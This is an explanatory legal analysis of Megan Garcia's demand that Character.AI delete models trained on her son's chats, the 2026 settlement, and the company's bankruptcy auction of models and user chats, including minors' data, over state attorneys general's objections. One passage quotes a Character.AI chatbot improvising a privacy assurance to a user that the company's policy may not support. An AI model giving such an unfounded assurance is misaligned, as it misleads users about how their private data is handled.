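In public, Garcia talked less about deleting models than about what children give away and who controls it afterwards. In her 2025 interview with Futurism, she said that her son's data was "being recycled into an LLM to make it better." She said that a best friend might screenshot a secret and share it with the whole school, whereas children assume a chatbot is safe because it isn't a person, and they don't think about what happens to their data. This matters to the legal question of adequate payment, because an exchange is hard to call fair if one side didn't know what he was handing over.

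In September 2025 Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages, although her lawyers had reviewed them. She said Character.AI had claimed that the messages were its confidential "trade secrets". She objected to this secrecy and to the company's use of children's private thoughts to train its products. She made six requests to Congress, none of them for model deletion. In the one about data, she asked for a guarantee that companies could not use trade secrecy to keep parents from their own children's data.

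If Garcia accurately described Character.AI's position that the chats were trade secrets, that position would be in tension with any later argument that one boy's chats were worthless, because information generally qualifies as a trade secret only if its secrecy gives it economic value. This point has limited weight, however, since companies in litigation mark all sorts of documents as confidential, often to protect something else in them.

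### Commentary and later lawsuits

Most legal commentary on the case seems to have passed over the deletion demand. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, treated the ruling as part of a wave of online addiction suits and predicted that it would encourage more of them. Tech Justice Law, one of the two organizations representing Garcia, has a case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, that lists unjust enrichment among the claims but doesn't mention deletion. Neither does *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, which advised her lawyers on how the technology worked. The likely reason is that the rulings on speech and product liability mattered immediately to every chatbot company, while a decision on remedies was probably years away.

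Scholars of the remedy noticed that private plaintiffs had started to ask for it, and they were wary. Wilf-Townsend saw a serious flaw in it. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that deletion often burdens innocent parties without much penalizing those to blame, because many different companies build and use the components of an AI system. Garcia's case fits that concern quite well. By the time she sued, the founders had been paid and had returned to Google, and Character.AI was moving to models that other companies had built.

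Copyright suits have attracted more of this discussion. *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) devotes a section to The New York Times's effort to "disgorge and destroy" OpenAI. A copyright owner has a firmer basis for such a demand because the Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether a trained model counts as an infringing copy is still debatable, but Garcia had no comparable statute to cite.

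Her lawyers probably repeated the demand in their next case. In December 2024 they sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Texas on behalf of two more families. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) also lists injunctive relief in its title, which could include model deletion. Its front page carries the docket number of Garcia's Florida case, apparently by mistake, which suggests that the lawyers used her complaint as a template. Families filed three more suits in September 2025. One of the suits, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025), accused the programmers of designing an abusive product, marketing it to children and walking away "a billion dollars richer." This accusation also concerns enrichment, but it focuses more on the money than on the models.

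### The settlement

The parties settled before any court considered deletion. The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) quotes a January 7, 2026, filing that announced "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them." Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the settlement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case.

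The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), and nothing is publicly known about what they provide for Sewell's data or the models. A settlement of "all claims" would include unjust enrichment, so the deletion demand ended with the rest of the case. Discovery had been due to run until May 4, 2026, but the settlement ended it before any public answer on whether Google ever had the chats.

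The defendants may have agreed to give Garcia copies of her son's chats or to delete the chats from the company's database. Either would have been a small concession. Character.AI is much less likely to have promised to delete every model trained on minors' chats, since state attorneys general were objecting to the sale of such models in its bankruptcy later that year.

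## The sale of Character.AI's models and chats in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with Garcia. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it was seeking to sell or license "all or substantially all of its assets." Jones lists AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations among those assets. Garcia had asked whether the company could keep models trained on her son's chats, and the bankruptcy court has to decide whether the company can sell models trained on the chats of millions of people, many of them children.

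### From the petition to the auction

Disney made the opening offer for part of the assets, in an agreement dated October 13. The next day 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice reserving their right to object. (The Minnesota Attorney General's Office includes the District when it counts 40 attorneys general in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).) They wanted any buyer to honor users' opt-outs, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). In early November Character.AI filed a draft sale contract that left out all nine of the states' conditions, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

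Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidding rules on November 4. Ten days later, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder, or "stalking horse", for everything outside the Disney deal. A stalking horse sets the auction's minimum price and usually gets a fee if it is outbid. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on some liabilities, and would get $350,000 if it lost. The firm was one day old, and Character.AI asked the court to keep its backer's name confidential, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The company then disclosed that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on November 24, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), which cites The Wall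 Street Journal.

By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District. They objected to the Smirks and Pangs sale in a filing that Jones dates to November 20. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the sale involves more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The states had also objected to the Disney license. Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) counts "at least 42 states" and the District in that group, which explains some of the conflicting totals in the press.

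Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's brand, apps, AI models and some other assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives only the cash part, so the other consideration must be worth at least about $7 million. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims the company held, for $20 million. The company's announcement doesn't specify whether the license covers model weights. If it does, Disney will have a copy of the models, as Google already does.

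The two bids total about $52 million, roughly a fiftieth of what Google paid in 2024. They also give a rough idea of the value of the chats, which nobody had estimated in Garcia's case. Divided among the 21 million US accounts, the $32 million bid comes to about $1.50 per account. The chats alone must be worth less, since the bid also covers the brand, the software and users abroad. Such a low figure would have weakened any argument that one teenager's chats were worth a lot, although a bankruptcy auction is a poor guide to their value to a growing company in 2023.

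Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to close both deals around December 31.

### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

A bankrupt company can usually sell its property if it gives the judge a sound business reason. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of "personally identifiable information" if the company's privacy policy, on the day it filed for bankruptcy, prohibited transfers of such data to outsiders. The company may then sell the data if the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise, the judge must approve the sale after a hearing and with advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman, and must find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

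Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states responded by quoting the same policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Companies often promise not to sell data in their everyday operations but reserve the right to transfer it if the business is sold. If Character.AI's policy does this, both sides can quote it accurately. In an October 27 filing, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026).

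That filing also quotes a Character.AI chatbot assuring a user that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay." The reply is better treated as evidence that the company misled users, which matters under state consumer law. Treating it as the company's privacy policy would be a stretch, because the chatbot improvised it.

Section 363 covers only the privacy policy in effect on the date of the bankruptcy filing, which is awkward for a service whose users wrote their messages over several years under different versions. The US Trustee asked the company to "make a record" of earlier versions and of how it told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

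At a hearing on October 30, Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. On November 18 the US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson to the role, according to the list of filings in Jones's article. She advises the judge and cannot veto a sale. The Code lets her report on the privacy policy, consumers' potential losses or gains, and alternatives that would harm their privacy less. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said Thomson would file reports before the company could sell anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). No report from her seems to have become public by early December.

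### Are model weights personal information?

The Code defines personally identifiable information as a person's name, home address, email address, home phone number, Social Security number or credit card number, if the person gave it to the company to get a product for personal use. A birth date also counts if it is linked to one of these, as does other information about an identified person if disclosing it would lead someone to identify or contact them.

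A user's email address clearly qualifies. The chats stored under it are less certain to qualify, because a message about a parent's drinking can be intensely private without helping a stranger find the child who wrote it. Model weights are the least likely to qualify, because no user gave them to the company and they are not about any identified person. If a model had memorized a user's name and phone number, that tiny fraction of its contents might qualify.

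European regulators take a broader view. According to Jones, the European Data Protection Board has warned that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model, and it lists deleting the model as a possible remedy for unlawful use of the data. No American bankruptcy court appears to have decided the question.

The restriction in section 363 therefore probably doesn't protect the models, so the states have to rely on other laws and on the judge's power to refuse a sale or put conditions on it. Thomson may still address the models because, according to Jackson, the court told her to review any sale involving AI-related assets, a category wider than the Code's definition.

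### What the states want left out

The states asked Shannon to exclude some categories of sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. They cited the FTC's orders against Kurbo and Everalbum, according to Jones. They also argued that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, particularly chats that users wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data.

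As Jones describes it, this request is milder than Garcia's, because the states want the models kept out of the sale, not destroyed. Shannon could decline to approve that part of the sale without ruling that deletion is a proper remedy for unlawful training. The practical effect might be similar to deletion, because Character Technologies would have no app left in which to run the models, but it could still try to sell them to someone else.

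The FTC orders are weak support for arguing that a court must exclude the models, since the companies agreed to them. They are more useful as evidence that the remedy is workable. The states also have a stronger proportionality argument than Garcia, whose claim involved one child's chats, because minors hold about a tenth of the US accounts in the sale. The real share is probably higher, since that figure relies on the ages users declared. But it doesn't measure how much of the training data came from minors, because many accounts are barely used and the company has barred under-18s from open-ended chats since late 2025.

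On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs would not receive any accounts of users under 18 "or their associated data." This was a significant concession, probably made because of the states' objections. The table compares it with what the states had asked for.

| Asset | States' request | Company's December 2 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and chats of current minors | Leave out | Left out |
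| Chats that adult users wrote as minors | Leave out | Unclear |
| Adults' chats on sensitive subjects | Leave out | Transferred with the platform |
| Models trained on any of these | Leave out | Models transferred, with no exception mentioned |

The second row could cover a lot of people. Someone who was 16 in 2023 is now an adult, and the company's wording seems to allow their old chats to move to the buyer. The company also didn't say it would delete the minors' chats that aren't transferred.

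The last row is essentially Garcia's complaint. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, who co-wrote *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, raised the same problem with Shannon in a November 12 letter. He wrote that users' chats are built into the company's models and that "there is precedent for demanding algorithmic disgorgement." Rijo, in *What the therapist bot heard* (2026), notes that the letter is not a formal objection and that Winters does not request a particular order in it.

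### Kentucky's allegations and the company's records

Kentucky, which joined the objection, is also suing the company. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the suit on January 8, 2026, the day after the filing that announced Garcia's settlement. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* calls this the first suit by a state against an AI chatbot company. According to Jones, Coleman alleged that Character.AI failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and hid this from the public.

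The claim about children under 13 provides a basis for applying COPPA that Garcia's case lacks, because Sewell was too old for the law to cover him. If Coleman can prove it, the facts would closely resemble those in the Kurbo case. But these are still allegations, and a court would also need to know which models the company trained on those children's data.

The company may have records that show this. According to the states' filings, as reported by Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records identifying, "in material respects," where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. These records of data provenance are close to what Garcia had wanted the company to disclose to the court.

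If the records are good, the company can hardly claim that no one can tell which models used minors' chats, and the court could exclude only those models. If the records are poor, the company made a false statement to its buyer. "Material respects" also allows for partly adequate records, such as ones that trace a dataset to "user chats, 2023" without separating children from adults. Such records would be enough to identify the affected models but not to retrain them without the children's data.

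The buyer has limited reason to check. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 includes promises from Character.AI about consents, age checks and minors, but that these promises expire when the sale closes. The states complained that bidders had received information about safety failures and legal risks that the court had not received. Jones argues that Shannon should pause the sale until someone has reviewed the provenance records. This seems right for the models at least, since a review would cost little compared with a $32 million sale and would be much harder to arrange afterwards.

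### The case for letting the sale go ahead

Character.AI disputes that the deal is a data sale. It says that Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to run it, and that user information has to move so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a reasonable point, because the service has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it, and many of them would be upset to lose years of conversations.

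The other argument is that destroying or withholding the models might leave less money for creditors, who could include other families who have sued over harm to their children. Bankruptcy exists largely to pay creditors, so deleting models costs bystanders more here than it did in the FTC cases. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, called the auction a success "for all of our stakeholders," and Jones accepts that a court would want to sell the assets before they lose value.

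It is hard to tell how much less, because the company has announced a single price for the whole package. A buyer could fine-tune an open model on adults' chats instead, so the company's own fine-tuned versions may be a modest part of the price.

The company also says in a press release that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. The November contract contained no such commitment for the period after the sale, and it required that the court's order impose no obligations the buyer hadn't accepted. The terms may have changed at the auction. Unless the judge writes the commitment into his order, users would have to rely on the company's statement.

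### What "free and clear" means for later claims

Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, which section 363 allows under certain conditions. A buyer who keeps running the whole business can sometimes inherit the seller's legal liabilities. A free-and-clear order prevents this, so people with claims must seek payment from the seller's remaining assets, including the sale proceeds. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court applied this rule to employees' discrimination claims against the airline. The Smirks and Pangs contract requires an order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before closing.

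Suppose Shannon signs such an order, and in 2027 another parent sues over chats from 2024 and asks for the same remedy as Garcia. Smirks and Pangs would then have the platform's models, and the order would protect it from claims about old chats. Character Technologies would have the sale money, so the parent might get a payment, but it's not clear whom a judge could order to delete anything.

A state might do better, because a buyer must still run the business lawfully after the sale. Kentucky could argue that each day of running a model trained unlawfully on children's data is a new violation. The same appeals court held in *In re Torwico Electronics* (1993) that a state's order to clean up an ongoing pollution hazard was not a claim that bankruptcy wipes out. But that case was about a company's own duty to clean up, and a court would have to extend it considerably to cover a buyer of AI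 models.

### Sewell's chats and the families

It isn't publicly known whether Character.AI holds Sewell's chats or trained on them. Jones describes both questions as open. The company evidently still had the messages during Garcia's lawsuit, because her lawyers reviewed them, but the confidential settlement may have required it to delete them. If his account still exists and lists his real date of birth, the company's concession should keep it out of the sale, since he would have been 17 in December 2026.

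Sewell used the app before the company moved to open models, so his chats are most likely to have influenced its older, in-house models. If the company reused old training sets, it could also have fine-tuned later models on his chats. The provenance records might show which models were trained on them, but only if the records identify individual accounts.

Garcia's view of the sale is unclear. Jones lists no filings from her, her lawyers or another family, but his list is selective, so one of them may still have taken a position. Jones dates the final dismissal of her case to October 2026, the same month as the bankruptcy petition. If the company still owed her settlement money then, she would be a creditor and would stand to gain from a higher price for the models she had wanted deleted.
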